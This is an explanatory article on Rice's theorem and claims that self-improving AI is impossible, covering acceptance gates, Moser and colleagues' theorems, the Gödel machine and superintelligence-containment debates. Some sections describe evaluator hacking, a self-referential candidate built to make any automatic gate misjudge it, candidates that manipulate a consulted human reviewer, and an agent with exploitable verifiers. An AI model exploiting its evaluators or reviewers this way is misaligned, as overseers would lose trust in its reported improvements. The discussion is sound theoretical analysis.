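# Rice's theorem and the claim that self-improving AI is impossible

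## The self-improvement loop and Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the mathematical study of which questions a step-by-step procedure, or algorithm, can answer. Rice proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) that no algorithm can inspect an arbitrary computer program and always report correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none does. Being better than another program looks like a property of this kind, and some writers infer that an AI system could never reliably improve itself. This inference applies a theorem about programs to a process of trial and replacement.

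### The loop

In a self-improvement loop, a proposer repeatedly generates candidate changes to a system, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. A person or a program can fill either role. The gate uses a score, which is the standard for deciding whether one version is better than another. The current version is called the incumbent.

A home baker improving a bread recipe illustrates the parts of a self-improvement loop. The current recipe is the incumbent. The baker acts as the proposer by suggesting a change, such as adding more water. The household then tastes both loaves blind and votes. The vote is the gate, and if the wetter dough wins, its recipe becomes the new incumbent. But the baker wants bread that the household will enjoy for years, and no single vote measures that. The performance one cares about, here the household's enjoyment over those years, is the true score, and it may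 be impossible to compute. The vote is a bounded score, which is a computable stand-in for the true score with a fixed limit on how much testing goes into it.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) describe self-modifying AI systems in much the same way. The candidate may be a patch to the system's code, a rewritten prompt or a new checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model). The gate may be a suite of tests, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a model trained to grade outputs). They write the gate as a function V(p, q) of the incumbent p and the candidate q, where q replaces p if the value is 1 and p stays if it is 0. They also require the gate to always return an answer, since a gate that runs forever leaves the loop stuck.

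In recursive self-improvement, a system's gains also make it better at finding further gains. A software team gets a weak version of this when it speeds up its own compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, because the team can then build and try more changes in a day.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) took the idea much further. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The phrase now refers to rapidly accelerating growth in AI ability driven by AI improving AI. Good's argument concerns only the proposer.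 The passage doesn't explain how a machine would tell a better design from a worse one. The gate must do this, and Rice's theorem bears on the gate.

### Programs that may never stop

A program takes an input and either stops with an output or runs for ever. For example, a program that counts upwards in search of an odd number divisible by two will never stop. Mathematicians therefore say that a program computes a partial function, which is a rule that gives an output for some inputs and possibly none for others. Two programs compute the same partial function if they stop on the same inputs and give the same outputs, even if their code is different. Every function that some program computes has infinitely many programs because, as Fox (2024) explains in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, a programmer can always add pointless loops that delay the answer without changing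 it.

A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as input, as compilers and virus scanners do. We can therefore ask yes-or-no questions about programs and look for an algorithm that answers them. Church and Turing independently gave "algorithm" an exact meaning in 1936, as Bédard recounts in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). Turing defined it with a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Ordinary programming languages, given unlimited memory and time, can compute exactly what Turing's machines can.

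A question is decidable if some algorithm stops with the correct answer for every input. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm stops with "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no.

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu set out the usual proof in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024). Suppose an algorithm H could always determine this. We could then build a program d that takes the text of any program as input and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If H outputs "yes", d goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "no", d stops at once. When run on its own text, d would therefore stop if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

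Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither the halting problem nor this proof appears in Turing's 1936 paper, although most textbooks credit the result to it. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing digits. He proved, among other things, that it is undecidable whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent in difficulty to the halting problem. Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Davis published the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit.

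Halting is semi-decidable, because one can run the program and output "yes" if it stops. The opposite property, that a program never stops on a given input, is not semi-decidable. If it were, one could alternate steps of the two procedures until one of them output "yes". One of them always would, so the halting problem would be decidable, which it is not.

### The theorem and its proof

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, so two programs that compute the same partial function either both have it or both lack it. "Sorts every list correctly" is semantic. Any other property is syntactic. Some syntactic properties, such as "has fewer than a hundred lines", can be checked by counting. Others are undecidable, such as "stops on input 0 and has an even number of characters in its code". An algorithm for deciding this property would also solve the halting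 problem for input 0, which is undecidable, because one can make any program's length even by adding a blank character if needed.

A property is trivial if every program has it or none does. In its modern form, Rice's theorem is then the following:

*Let C be a set of partial functions that programs can compute. Suppose C contains at least one such function and leaves out at least one. Then no algorithm takes an arbitrary program as input, always stops, and outputs "yes" exactly when the function that the program computes belongs to C.*

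Every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. The proof is a reduction that turns any algorithm for deciding such a property into one for deciding the halting problem.

1. Suppose an algorithm D decides C.
2. Some programs loop for ever on every input. They all compute the same function, the one with no outputs at all; call it the empty function. Assume that C leaves it out. (If C contains it, swap D's "yes" and "no" and run the proof on the opposite property instead.)
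3. C contains at least one function. Pick a program b that computes it.
4. Now take any program a and any input i. To find out whether a stops on i, write a new program t. On an input x, t first runs a on i and throws away the result. It then runs b on x and returns b's output.
5. If a stops on i, t gets through its first stage and behaves exactly as b does, so the function it computes is in C. If a never stops on i, t never reaches its second stage. It computes the empty function, which is not in C.
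6. Run D on the text of t. "Yes" means that a stops on i, and "no" means that it does not. Writing t takes only some copying and pasting, and D always stops, so this procedure decides the halting problem. No procedure can, so D does not exist.

Nobody runs t; D only reads its code. The proof uses the assumption that C is semantic in steps 5 and 6, where D must give t the same verdict as b even though their code differs.

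Suppose there were a perfect checker for sorting programs. Let a be a program that searches for a counterexample to some unproved conjecture about whole numbers and stops if it finds one. Let t be a program that runs a and then sorts its input. Then t is a correct sorting program exactly when the conjecture is false, so the checker would have to settle that conjecture and every other one of the same form.

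Rice originally stated the result for sets of whole numbers that a program can list. He concluded that there is no general method for getting any information about such a set from the program that lists it, but immediately added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Fox stresses the same point. The theorem rules out an algorithm that is right about every program, but leaves open whether one can establish the property for a particular program.

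Banning endless loops does not remove the problem. Rice proved that the result about listed sets still holds when every program stops on every input. For any program a and input i, we can write a program that, on input x, runs a on i for x steps and outputs 1 if a has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops, and it outputs 0 on every input exactly when a never stops on i. So no algorithm can decide "outputs 0 everywhere", even among programs that always stop. For such programs, a question about the output on one input can be answered by running the program.

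### When "better" falls under the theorem

J(p) denotes the true score of program p, and a candidate q improves on the incumbent p if J(q) > J(p). This is a relation between two programs, but Rice's theorem applies to properties of a single program. Moser and colleagues therefore fix p, which makes "scores higher than p" a property of q alone.

The score must meet two conditions for Rice's theorem to apply. It must depend only on behaviour, so that programs computing the same function get the same score, and it must give some computable function a higher score than another. Let p compute the lower-scoring function. A program for the higher-scoring function beats p, and p does not beat itself, so some programs have the property of beating p and some lack it. The property is semantic because the score depends only on behaviour. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether any given program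 beats p.

A score that can take more than one value is not quite enough. If it records accuracy and courtesy separately, two programs can have different scores with neither one higher. The choice of incumbent, p, also matters. If no program beats p, then "scores higher than p" is true of no program, so a gate that rejects everything is always right.

Many natural scores meet both conditions, including the success rate on a set of tasks with no time limit. Scores that reward speed do not, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. Fox proves that no non-trivial property that caps running time is semantic, since every function has slower and slower programs. Rice's theorem alone does not settle the question for these scores, and the answer depends on the details of the score. If the score is the result of one test with a ten-second limit, the question can be decided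 by running the program for ten seconds and checking the result.

A gate is sound if it never accepts a candidate that is not an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. Moser and colleagues observe that either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A gate that always stopped and was both sound and complete for every possible candidate would be a general verifier. Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier for any score that meets the two conditions. Moser and colleagues also prove stronger results about gates.

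Less extreme gates fail in the same two directions. Moser and colleagues give a program a score of 1 if it stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. Suppose the incumbent immediately outputs 0, so its score is 0. Consider two gates that each run the candidate on input 0 for at most 1,000 steps. The cautious gate accepts only if the candidate stops within that limit and outputs 1. The lenient gate rejects only if the candidate stops within that limit with some other output.

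| Candidate on input 0 | Improvement? | Cautious gate | Lenient gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 after 10 steps | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Outputs 1 after 5,000 steps | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| Outputs 0 after 10 steps | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| Never stops | No | Rejects | Accepts |

With this incumbent, the cautious gate is sound but not complete, and the lenient gate is complete but not sound. Raising the limit to a million steps would let the cautious gate accept the slow candidate in the second row, but at any limit it would still reject slower improvements. The lenient gate would still accept programs that never stop, however high the limit. Without a limit, the cautious gate becomes a semi-decision procedure, which means it eventually accepts every real improvement but runs forever on a candidate that never stops.

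## The argument that self-improvement is impossible, and its missing step

No gate can be right about every candidate, and some writers conclude from this that an AI cannot improve itself. The strong version of the claim is that self-improvement cannot happen at all, or cannot get past a certain point. The weak version is that it can happen, but the need for testing makes it slow.

### The argument as its authors make it

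Both versions appear in *Runaway AI not likely* (LaForge, 2023), a post to a mailing list about future technology. LaForge argues against the "hard takeoff" that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about, in which an AI improves itself too quickly for people to step in. He thinks Rice's theorem and the halting problem cast doubt on this, because even an AI that is an expert programmer cannot predict whether its new code will work on all inputs or trap it in an endless loop. It would therefore have to test and debug the code, which takes time and resources. LaForge also thinks that at least two AIs would have to take turns improving each other, and that each would restore the other from a backup if something went wrong.

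The argument so far is the weak version, but LaForge goes on to infer that no single AI can become superhuman at every task, because trade-offs will trap it in a "local maximum", a design that every small change makes worse. LaForge ends the post more mildly, calling a hard takeoff possible but not likely. By then LaForge has added two reasons that do not depend on the theorem: an AI can learn most things only through experiment and observation, and it could hardly gather the necessary hardware without anyone noticing.

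The weak version may well be right, but Rice's theorem doesn't cover how long a test takes. The claim about the local maximum doesn't follow from the theorem either. An AI is stuck in a local maximum when its proposer offers only small changes and all of them are worse. A perfect gate would correctly reject them all and leave the AI stuck. LaForge's backups count against the strong version, because if a bad rewrite can be undone, the AI doesn't need to predict whether a rewrite will work before trying it. The rescuer doesn't have to be a second AI either, since a timer that reloads the last working version would deal with endless loops.

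*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists many possible obstacles to recursive self-improvement. It discusses Rice's theorem in connection with one design, in which a system searches all possible programs up to some length for a better version of itself. Yampolskiy writes that it is impossible to test an arbitrarily chosen program for a property such as being very intelligent, and that testing is "of course necessary" to evaluate redesigned code. He then grants that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem.

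For designed programs, Yampolskiy sees a different difficulty, that every change is a trade-off. If one version is better at chess and another is better at poker, it is hard to say which is the improvement. But this is a question about what the true score should be, and it would be just as hard if every property of programs were decidable.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use Rice's theorem to prove that improvement is undecidable in general. They also present a theorem about a class of self-modifying programs that they define. Such a program can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps, provided that its gate accepts everything. It goes through all possible texts in order, holding the current one as data, until it reaches the right one, and then replaces itself with that text. The program can therefore reach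 every better version of itself, but it has no general method of recognising one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that computability limits bound recursive self-improvement "without precluding its existence". Moser and colleagues likewise say that their own theorems do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur.

### The unstated premise

Neither LaForge nor Yampolskiy sets out the strong version step by step. Written out in full, it would go something like this:

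1. A system can improve itself only by replacing its current program with a better one.
2. Being better than the current program is a non-trivial semantic property.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide such a property correctly for every program.
4. An AI system is a program, so any method it uses to judge candidates is an algorithm.
5. A system can improve itself only if it can judge every possible candidate correctly.
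6. Therefore, no AI system can improve itself.

Premises 1 to 4 hold for many natural scores, but the conclusion follows only with premise 5, which neither author states and which is false.

Improvement doesn't require judging every possible candidate correctly. The home baker, for example, cannot try every recipe, and the household would surely misjudge some of them. The bread still gets better if the votes are right often enough on the loaves the baker actually makes. Similarly, an AI system's gate has to accept enough real improvements to outweigh its mistakes on the candidates that the system's proposer generates.

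The mistake is a quantifier error, a confusion about "every" and "some". Rice's theorem shows that for every gate, there is some candidate it fails to judge correctly. Self-improvement would be impossible only if every combination of a proposer and a gate failed to raise the true score, which is a far stronger claim. Every spell-checker misses some misspellings, but people who use one still make fewer of them in their final text.

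Rice's theorem rules out a single test that judges every program correctly. Yampolskiy takes it to mean that nobody can test an arbitrarily chosen program for intelligence, as if the theorem were about each program. For any single candidate, a correct gate exists, because either the gate that always accepts or the gate that always rejects is right about it. For any finite list of candidates, there is a gate that looks up the right verdicts in a table, though finding out what belongs in the table may be very hard. Undecidability arises only for infinite collections of programs, and no real system will ever consider more than a finite number of candidates.

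### An endless series of improvements

A counterexample shows that the strong version fails even for a system that keeps improving forever. Let the true score J(p) be the number of whole numbers, starting from 0, for which program p stops and correctly outputs whether the number is prime. Any other question with infinitely many cases would also work, as long as some algorithm can answer it.

Let Pₙ be a program that outputs whether its input is prime when the input is less than n, and loops forever when the input is n or more. For example, P₄ gives correct answers for 0, 1, 2 and 3 and never stops on larger inputs. P₅ gives the same answers and also correctly outputs that 4 is not prime. So J(P₄) = 4 and J(P₅) = 5, and in general J(Pₙ) = n.

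This score meets both conditions for Rice's theorem, so no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program beats P₄. The same is true if P₄ is replaced by any other program in the series.

It is nevertheless easy to build a loop that improves Pₙ for ever:

- The proposer copies the incumbent's text and raises the number n in it by one.
- The gate compares the two texts. It accepts the candidate if this number has gone up by one and nothing else has changed, and it rejects all other candidates.

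The gate always stops, because it only compares two pieces of text. It is sound when the incumbent belongs to the series. Pₙ and Pₙ₊₁ give the same answers below n and none above it. On n, Pₙ₊₁ gives the right answer and Pₙ gives none. This proof covers every n, so the gate never has to run either program. The gate is not complete, since it would reject Pₙ₊₂, which is even better. But if the loop starts from P₀, it can always move to the next program, and every change it makes is an improvement.

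The proposer and the gate are separate from Pₙ here, but they can be built into it so that Pₙ improves *itself*. Yampolskiy describes a formal definition by Mahoney in which a self-improving program outputs its successor when it receives the input −1. Pₙ can do this by printing its own text with one number changed. In a standard trick that Zhang and colleagues also use, a program prints its own text by storing a template of its code as data and filling in the template with a copy of that data. The gate then becomes unnecessary, because the proof guarantees that the successor is better.

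The theorem also does not rule out exponential growth, which LaForge set out to cast doubt on. If the series starts from P₁ and each program doubles the number instead of adding one, the score doubles with every replacement. The proof that each version beats the last is essentially the same.

The strong version is therefore invalid, because premises 1 to 4 are true of this system and it improves anyway. The example does not show that an AI could improve in any way that matters. If we delete the part of Pₙ that checks the size of the input, we get a program that answers correctly for every number and beats every program in the series, and a programmer would write that program to begin with. The later programs also contain no new method, since P₀ already contains the code for testing primes but never runs it. Nor does one gain make the next easier to find, so this is not recursive self-improvement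 in the sense that worried Good. Mahoney's bound on how much information such a series can gain concerns how far improvement can go, as does Wiedermann's argument that intelligence has a place in a hierarchy of ever harder problems.

The series also helps with another impossibility proof, which Yampolskiy sketches without using Rice's theorem. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of its method, so it could solve the problem all along. This contradicts the assumption, so Yampolskiy concludes that no program can rewrite itself into one that solves a problem it could not solve before.

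The proof depends on what "can solve" means. P₄ loops for ever if we ask it about the number 4, but on input −1 it outputs P₅, which gives the right answer. In Yampolskiy's sense, P₄ could therefore solve the problem from the start. We can use the words this way, but then self-improvement is "impossible" even for a series of programs whose scores rise for ever. By the same reasoning, students never learn anything, because studying counts as part of how they solve a problem.

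### Are an AI's own rewrites like arbitrary programs?

A defender of the strong version could reply that everyone agrees one can reason about toy examples like Pₙ, but that a highly capable AI's rewrites would be so complex that they would be no easier to check than arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy offers some support for this, arguing that a squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works, and that a system that can at first analyse itself completely may lose that ability as it becomes more complex. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) goes furthest in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that generality puts a system beyond algorithmic certification, though his theorems are about safety and he allows that one can verify a fixed system at a single moment.

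People have already had this debate about safety. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in a 2021 paper that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Their proof has the same structure as the proof of Rice's theorem, except that the program built in step 4 ends by doing something harmful.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, identifies the same quantifier error. It points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers have verified particular programs, including an operating system. Fox separately objects that containment may not be a semantic property, since it may also depend on how a machine works.

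Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the point about particular programs. They assumed that a superintelligence might run any program as part of its work, so checking the superintelligence would mean checking arbitrary programs. CSER replied that engineers could design an AI that does not do this. Being able to run any program is also different from running programs at random. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program, but has reasons for choosing what to work on.

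The same mistake occurs in discussions of AIs that read each other's code. The LessWrong forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* discusses whether the theorem prevents one AI from learning anything reliable from another's source code. One commenter, who co-wrote the CSER response, answered that this reasoning "proves too much", since it would mean that nobody could show anything about any program. Another commenter mentioned programming languages such as Coq, whose compiler accepts a program only if it can establish that the program always stops. An AI that wrote its new versions in such a language would avoid LaForge's endless loops, but the compiler would also reject some programs that would have stopped.

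A person can write a perfect ten-line program to search for a counterexample to an open conjecture and still not be able to say whether it will stop. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is it possible for an intelligence to simulate itself?* makes the opposite mistake in claiming that the halting problem shows only that some programs are so badly written that nobody can say what they do. A proposer could also generate candidates that are exactly as hard to judge as arbitrary programs, by putting an arbitrary program in front of some useful code, as in step 4 of the proof of Rice's theorem. So the defender is right that restricting attention to the rewrites of one AI does not automatically escape the theorem.

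But this doesn't repair the argument. Even if every gate misjudges some of the candidates that a certain AI proposes, a gate may still accept improvements, and these may outweigh its mistakes. The AI can also use a different proposer, or a gate that rejects anything it cannot judge. It will then miss some improvements, as the gate for Pₙ does, but find others.

A system's complexity also matters less than it seems, because a gate only has to compare two versions, which may share most of their code. Suppose the true score is the number of tasks an AI eventually solves from a fixed list of 1,000, with no time limit. A component nobody understands handles 900 of the tasks, and a simple component handles the other 100. The AI repairs a bug in the simple component, which now solves one more task, and changes nothing else. Its score has risen by exactly one, so the new version is certainly better.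 This is true even if nobody can work out the score before or after the repair, since that would require working out whether the component nobody understands ever finishes its tasks.

The defender's reply is most plausible when a change affects many parts of a system. Training a neural network can alter billions of numbers at once, and nobody can generally prove which of two networks is better by comparing their numbers. Developers have to rely on tests, which may well mislead them more often as systems become more complex. CSER concedes that complex programs can have consequences that are unpredictable in practice. But how often tests mislead developers is an empirical question, and Rice's theorem provides no estimate. LaForge observes that the theorem applies to humans as much as to AI. Human engineers have nevertheless spent years improving AI systems without fully understanding how they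 work.

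## What no automatic gate can do, and what a limited one can

An AI system can improve itself without a gate that judges every candidate correctly, but its developers may still want to know what a gate can guarantee. Rice's theorem covers only gates that must judge every possible program. Moser and colleagues also consider gates that only have to find one improvement in a list, and gates that make random choices or ask a person. They prove that a gate can offer weaker versions of the lost guarantees if it considers a limited number of candidates for a limited time. They have written out their three main theorems in Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs.

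### A candidate that does the opposite

Theorem 1 uses the score and incumbent from the table of cautious and lenient gates. A program scores 1 if it stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and the incumbent p immediately outputs 0. Moser and colleagues prove that this score has no general verifier, and they acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. But their proof also gives a method for constructing, from any gate V, a particular candidate q that V misjudges.

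On input 0, q does the following:

1. It assembles a copy of its own text, using the template trick that lets a program print itself.
2. It runs the gate on p and this text, which gives the value V(p, q).
3. It outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if the gate rejects.

Suppose V accepts q. Then q outputs 0 and scores no higher than p, so V is not sound, because it has accepted a candidate that is not an improvement.

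Suppose instead that V rejects q. Then q outputs 1 and beats p, so V has rejected an improvement. V is not complete.

V always stops, so there is no third possibility. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program q containing a test of q exists. By the theorem, for any algorithm f that turns program texts into program texts, there is a program q that computes the same function as f(q). Here f takes a text e and writes the program "compute V(p, e), then output 0 if the result is 1, and 1 if it is 0".

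*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same trick with a librarian whose catalogue states whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up his own book's entry and does the opposite.

A developer who found q could add it to a list of exceptions so that the gate judged it correctly. But that would create a new gate, and the recipe would produce a new candidate for it. The recipe also works for any score that meets the two conditions for Rice's theorem. The program q then runs the gate and behaves like a low-scoring program if the gate accepts, and like a high-scoring one if it rejects.

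Moser and colleagues call q the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a proposer exploits predictable mistakes in the gate. The comparison fits only half of the theorem, because evaluator hacking gets bad changes accepted, while a gate that rejects q blocks a good change and lets nothing bad through.

### Finding a single improvement

A self-improvement loop needs only one improvement at a time, and finding one looks much easier than judging every candidate. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher, a program that receives the incumbent and the code of the proposer, which can generate an endless list of candidates. The searcher must always stop, and it must return an improvement from the list if there is one and otherwise report that it found none.

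Rice's theorem doesn't cover this task, because the searcher can pass over any candidate that it finds hard to judge. Theorem 2 shows that the task is still impossible if the searcher has to work for every proposer. For any searcher, there is a proposer that lists a special candidate q first and then repeats the incumbent p for ever. On input 0, q runs the searcher on this list. It outputs 0 if the searcher returns q, and 1 otherwise. The searcher then fails whatever it does:

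- If it returns q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement.
- If it returns p, it has also failed, because p does not beat itself.
- If it reports that it found nothing, then q outputs 1, so the first candidate on the list was an improvement.

The proof depends on the requirement that the searcher always stops, not on the length of the list, which contains only two different programs. A searcher without this requirement could run all the candidates on the list in alternation and return the first one that outputs 1. If the list contains a program that beats p, this searcher will eventually find one. Given the list above, it runs q, which runs the searcher, which runs q, and so on without end, so neither q nor the searcher ever stops. The searcher makes no mistake, because q never outputs anything and so is not an improvement.

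LaForge's suggestion that two AIs take turns improving each other doesn't avoid these results. Moser and colleagues point out that a single program can simulate a group of programs exchanging messages, so Theorem 1 also applies to the group, as long as replacing the proposer can change the group's score.

### Gates with coins, memory or secrets

A gate that makes random choices can't be right every time, so Moser and colleagues require only that it accept each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and each non-improvement with probability at most 1/3. They prove that no such gate can exist.

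Suppose such a gate existed and always stopped, however the coins fell. For any given pair of programs, there would then be a maximum number of tosses, because otherwise, by König's lemma, there would be an endless sequence of tosses on which the gate never stopped. An ordinary program could therefore go through every possible sequence of tosses and compute the exact probability that the gate accepts. For example, if the gate accepted after 6 of the 8 possible sequences of three tosses, the probability would be 3/4. A second gate could accept whenever this probability was at least 1/2. It would toss no coins and always be right, which Theorem 1 rules out.

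The condition applies to every candidate separately, so a gate that is right about 90% of a proposer's candidates and always wrong about the other 10% doesn't meet it. The result therefore doesn't rule out a gate that is usually right in practice.

A gate whose judgments depend on which candidates it has already seen has the same limitation. At any moment its memory has some definite content, and with that content fixed it is an ordinary gate, so the recipe produces a candidate that it misjudges.

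Developers can also keep the gate's code secret. This may prevent a proposer from constructing q, but q still exists, so the gate isn't both sound and complete. A proposer may learn to predict a secret gate from its past verdicts or from leaked reviews. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that edits the code around its own model. The agent has no access to the programs that score it or to the hidden tests, yet two of the verifiers the operator wrote remained exploitable for a full iteration. Ordinary flaws like these, which don't involve self-reference, are probably a greater danger in practice than q.

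### Gates that consult a person

Moser and colleagues state that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not an algorithm that always stops. The proof requires q to run the gate, and a program cannot run a person. *Infinity Machine* includes such a gate. If the agent changes itself and its score rises by a suspiciously large amount, the system holds the change for review. In the agent's autonomous mode, three automatic checks can replace human approval, and the theorems then apply.

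The theorems don't cover human judgement, but that is no evidence that human judgement is reliable. As far as anyone knows, people can't solve the halting problem by looking at code either. The theorems also apply again if candidates can consult the same person, because a candidate could ask whether the person would approve it and then behave in a way that makes the answer wrong.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, treats outside help as a resource that programs can query. No program that can query a given resource can solve the halting problem for all programs that can query the same resource. Lu also observes that a finite record of past answers doesn't extend what programs can compute, because a programmer could paste it into the code. A reward model trained on thousands of human verdicts is therefore still an automatic gate.

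A person's answers can still be enough for a complete guarantee if the range of possibilities is narrow. In Lu's example, a teacher has in mind a rule that adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and checks whether the total is odd. The learner must find out which digits the rule uses. If it asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary), the answers may fit two rules, one that uses the last two digits and one that uses only the third from last. If it instead asks about 1, 2 and 4, each answer shows whether the rule uses a particular digit. After those three questions, the learner can apply the rule correctly to every whole number without the teacher.

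This works because the learner knows in advance what kind of rule to expect. Lu proves that no algorithm can always produce a sufficient set of questions from the code of the possible rules alone, even if there are only two rules and both programs always halt. The two programs might compute the same function, and no finite number of tests can confirm this in general.

### What limits restore

Theorem 3 restores the guarantee by limiting the number of steps for which the searcher runs each program, the number of proposals it considers, and the time the proposer has to generate each one. A program's bounded score is 1 if it stops on input 0 within the step limit and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The searcher computes the incumbent's bounded score, then goes through the proposals, skipping any that take too long to generate, and returns the first one with a higher bounded score. If there is none,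 it reports that.

This searcher always stops. With a limit of 1,000 steps per program, 50 proposals and 200 steps to generate each proposal, it simulates at most 61,000 steps. Any candidate it returns has a higher bounded score than the incumbent. If the proposer generates all the proposals in time and at least one has a higher bounded score than the incumbent, the searcher will return one that does.

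The self-defeating candidate, q, now runs out of time. The cautious gate runs a candidate for up to 1,000 steps and accepts only an output of 1. If q finished in k steps, where k is at most 1,000, it would first have to run the gate, which would replay all k steps of q. The replay would take at least k steps, and q would still have to produce its output, so it would need more than k steps. This is a contradiction, so q doesn't finish within the limit. Its bounded score is therefore 0, and the gate correctly rejects it by that standard.

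If we let q keep running, it receives the gate's rejection and outputs 1. By the true score, the gate has missed an improvement, as Theorem 1 requires. Even with the limits, the gate can still be wrong about the true score. Moser and colleagues also show that a series of changes can raise the bounded score each time while the true score falls.

The searcher can calculate the limits from the incumbent and the proposer, and they can grow from one round to the next. The guarantee fails only if the score depends on what programs do beyond any limit the gate sets in advance.

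Moser and colleagues extend Theorem 3 to agents that act in an environment, under further assumptions. The agent must have finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of turns and a limit on its computation in each turn. The probabilities and rewards must be fractions that a program can calculate exactly. Without exact values, a program may be unable to tell whether one agent's expected reward is slightly higher than another's or exactly the same. Even then, a gate can accept a candidate if it can establish that the candidate's expected reward is higher by more than some margin.

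Even with these assumptions, exhaustive checking may take too long to be practical. An agent that receives one of ten possible observations on each of twenty turns could have 10²⁰ different histories. At a billion histories a second, checking them all would take about 3,000 years.

Theorems 1 and 2 allow for useful gates in restricted settings, and Moser and colleagues write that the theorems "do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur".

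### The Gödel machine

A gate can also require each candidate to come with a proof that it is better. Checking a finite proof takes finite time, so the gate always stops. The gate is sound if the proof system's axioms and rules are sound.

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a self-improving system around such a gate. Its initial software consists of an ordinary problem solver, which interacts with the environment, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the resources that computation uses and whatever is known about the environment. The designer also supplies a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

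The machine then looks for a rewrite as follows:

1. The proof searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs, giving each a share of the available time and gradually raising the limits.
2. A proof-writing program can extend its proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference. It can therefore never insert an invalid step.
3. The program also writes a candidate rewrite, called the switchprog.
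4. The machine checks whether the proof ends with a theorem of a particular form, stating that switching to the switchprog at a certain moment has higher utility than carrying on with the current software.
5. If it does and the moment has not yet passed, the switchprog takes control. It can replace all of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its current software, it continues to search for other rewrites. The proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite, and Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get trapped in a local maximum. This partly answers LaForge's worry, since a rewrite can be of any size. But the machine can still get stuck if better programs exist and it can't prove that any of them is better.

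A proof doesn't have to establish the exact utility of either option. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. It may be easy to prove that the speedup is worth the brief interruption, even if nobody can calculate how much reward the machine will eventually receive.

The search for proofs can be extremely slow. Each proof-writing program has an initial probability, and if a program could find a proof in n steps, the search takes roughly n divided by that program's probability. If programs are written in binary and each digit halves the probability, finding the proof with a 100-digit program takes about 10³⁰ times as many steps as running that program alone. Schmidhuber hopes the machine would find faster methods of proof by rewriting its own searcher, but it would have to find the first such rewrite with the original, slow searcher.

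Schmidhuber addresses whether Rice's theorem is a problem for the design. He says the machine cannot profit from an improvement whose usefulness is undecidable and "will therefore simply ignore it". (Strictly, the usefulness of a single improvement can be unprovable from given axioms, but not undecidable.) He adds that the infinite domains the theorem covers are irrelevant to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

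Schmidhuber also argues that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either. This reply is weaker, because people often improve software by trying a change and measuring the result. According to Zhang and colleagues, the practical systems that followed the Gödel machine use statistical evidence instead of requiring proof.

### What a proof-based gate misses

Moser and colleagues prove that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. Using the same score as before, they compare the set of pairs (p, q) where q provably beats p with the set where q actually beats p.

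A program can list the provable pairs. It goes through all possible texts in order of length, checks whether each is a valid proof that some program q beats some program p, and prints the pair if it is. Every pair the gate could accept will eventually appear.

No program can list all the true pairs. Suppose one could, and let q be a program that immediately outputs 1. Then q beats p exactly when p does not output 1 on input 0. To find out whether any given p outputs 1 on input 0, we could alternate between running p on that input and running the listing program. Either p would stop and we could read its output, or the pair (p, q) would appear on the list, which would mean that p does not output 1. We could then decide a question that Rice's theorem proves undecidable.

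So the gate must miss some true pairs. In fact, it must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, we could complete the list by adding them by hand.

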